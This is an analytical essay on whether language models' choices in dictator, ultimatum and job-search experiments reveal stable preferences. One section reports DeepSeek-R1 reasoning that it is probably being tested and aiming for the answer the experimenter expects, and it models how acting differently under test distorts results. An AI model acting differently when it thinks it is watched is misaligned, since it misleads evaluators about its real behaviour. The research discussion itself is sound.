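One decision in a game and one donation are both noisy measures of a person, so a study that uses them may find almost no correlation even if the link is real. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both measures have a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation is only 0.18, which a small study could easily miss. With better measurements that raise both reliabilities to 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.48.

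Querying a model repeatedly removes most of the sampling noise from its average split, but not the effects of a particular wording. A study of whether splits predict other behaviour would therefore need several wordings of the game and several versions of the other task. It would also need many models, because the correlation is calculated across models, though there are far fewer models than people to test.

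#### From one game to the next

Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both the dictator game and the ultimatum game under similar instructions, so their data allow a rough test. The models' average generosity across the five amounts has a rank correlation of about 0.45 between the two games. With ten models, the correlation must exceed roughly 0.65 to be statistically significant. GPT-4 gave the most in the dictator game but ranked sixth in the ultimatum game.

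A model with a real disposition to share could still rank differently in the dictator and ultimatum games, because an ultimatum offer also depends on the risk of rejection. But both games used the same wording, currency and amounts, so a model's dictator-game split should predict its ultimatum offer better than it predicts behavior in a task unrelated to economics experiments.

Cook and colleagues also used a simulated job search, a task less like the dictator game. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit *b* each day along with a job offer at a daily wage *w*. If it accepts, it earns *w* every day from then on. If it refuses, it collects the benefit and sees a new offer the next day. The aim is to maximise lifetime income, with a small chance of dying each day.

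The experiment tests whether a model's choices fit any stable preference, but it measures patience rather than generosity, so it can't show whether generous models stay generous. A worker who refuses every offer receives the benefit *b* each day, so accepting a wage below *b* is a mistake however impatient the worker is. A consistent worker should also have one threshold, refusing every wage below it and accepting every wage above it. Ideally, the patience implied by that threshold would stay the same when the benefit or the range of wages changes.

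In the job search, nearly all the models accepted some offers below the benefit. Larger models tended to make this mistake less often, but the two reasoning versions of Phi 4 made it more often than the ordinary version. Cook and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences are more fragile in the job search than in the dictator game, which is a reason for caution about longer tasks that require many decisions in sequence.

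Predictions would be most useful for agentic tasks, where a model might, for instance, have to divide a computing budget between its own work and another agent's. Einwiller and colleagues, Cook and colleagues, and Polachek and colleagues don't compare a model's splits with how it behaves as an agent, so their results leave open whether a model that gives away 5 dollars would also give up half its computing budget.

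### Stated and shown preferences

When Cook and colleagues questioned Gemma 3 and Phi 4 after the dictator game, the models' explanations matched their splits. Gemma 3's included the caveat that others might not find its choice equitable.

These conversations are weak evidence that stated preferences predict behaviour. The models gave their reasons after the split, so each could have fitted its explanation to the number it had already given. A better test would be to ask the models about fairness in one conversation and run the game in another, with no shared text. If models that recommend equal sharing in the first also split more evenly in the second, their statements have some predictive value.

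The questionnaire needs checking as well. Cook and colleagues cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who in 2025 challenged the reliability of current methods for evaluating models' preferences. If a model's stated values change with the format of the questions, a low correlation between those values and its behaviour could mean either that the model acts against its values or that the questionnaire measured them badly. Repeating both measurements in several formats would help to distinguish these explanations. The formula for noisy measurements applies here too.

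### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because the prompt looks like a test, even if it doesn't recognise the dictator game. A model that knows the game well could still treat the prompt as an ordinary request.

Polachek and colleagues reproduce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about how to divide 20 rupees in the ultimatum game. The model wrote that "maybe the experiment is testing whether participants follow the rational advice given." It then considered whether the user wanted the answer from game theory or a human-like one. Much of the reasoning concerns which answer the experimenter expects, and the other player's welfare hardly appears except as a possible cause of rejection.

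The prompt makes it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested, since it opens by welcoming the participant to a study of decision-making. Human volunteers also know that they are in an experiment, and List explains their giving partly by what they think the experimenter expects. Recognising the test becomes a problem when researchers use the result to predict behaviour in settings that don't look like tests.

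The size of the problem depends on how often a model treats a prompt as a test and how much this changes the share it keeps. If the model treats a prompt as a test with probability *q*, and keeps a share *t* when it does and *u* when it doesn't, its average retained share is *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *u*. Suppose that *t* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.7. If *q* is 0.9 in the experiment and 0.1 in ordinary use, the model keeps an average of 52 percent in the experiment and 68 percent in ordinary use. If *t* and *u* are equal, *q* doesn't affect the average.

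Researchers disagree about whether to disguise an experiment or explain it to the model. Cook and colleagues describe using unfamiliar games or disguising familiar ones. They disguised the job search after many models immediately identified it as a standard economics problem. Gui and Toubia, whom they also cite, argue for telling the model how the experiment works and what varies between conditions. They warn that a model that isn't told may behave inconsistently across conditions.

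Telling the model that it is in an experiment may give cleaner comparisons between conditions. A disguised task is better for predicting ordinary behaviour, provided that the disguise doesn't also change the social situation. Comparing both versions of the same task would show how far *t* and *u* differ.

### The case for consistent preferences

Cook and colleagues view the premises more favourably than the evidence so far might suggest. They describe the models' dictator-game preferences as consistent because the size of the pot made no meaningful difference to the offers. The models could have failed this test, as Sonnet did with rupees.

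They also argue that context moves the models in consistent directions, and their regressions mostly support this. When the prompt changed the model's role from adviser to Player A, six of the ten models gave significantly more, three barely changed, and only Phi 4 gave significantly less. The direction of the change is easier to predict than its size, since the increases ranged from 5 points for Mistral v0.3 to about 46 for Mistral Small 3.2.

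Other tasks provide supporting evidence. Cook and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and others in which a language model divided budgets between risky assets, between earlier and later payments, between people and between goods. Its choices were highly consistent, sometimes more so than people's. Choices are consistent in this sense if a single ranking of outcomes could explain all of them. If a buyer picks apples over equally affordable pears, and later picks pears over equally affordable apples, no single ranking explains both choices unless it ranks the two fruits equally.

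A simple habit can pass this test, though. A model that always spends half its budget on each of two goods, whatever their prices, would make the same choices as a buyer who maximises the product of the two quantities, so its choices would be perfectly consistent. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether the model weighs the goods against each other or just divides its budget by two.

Cook and colleagues could accept this. They define a preference as a structured description of how a model responds to incentives, norms and context, so a habit of dividing by two counts as a preference if it is regular enough. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "preference" means, and the premise about a trade-off matters only to people who mean more by the word than Cook and colleagues do.

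Consistent differences between models can be useful without being explained in terms of motives. A company that needs software to divide a shared budget among its customers might test DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 and find that one always gives more to the first customer listed and the other splits evenly. It could choose between them on that basis alone. It would need to run the test with its own system prompt, in several wordings and over the range of budgets it expects, and repeat it whenever the developer releases a new version.
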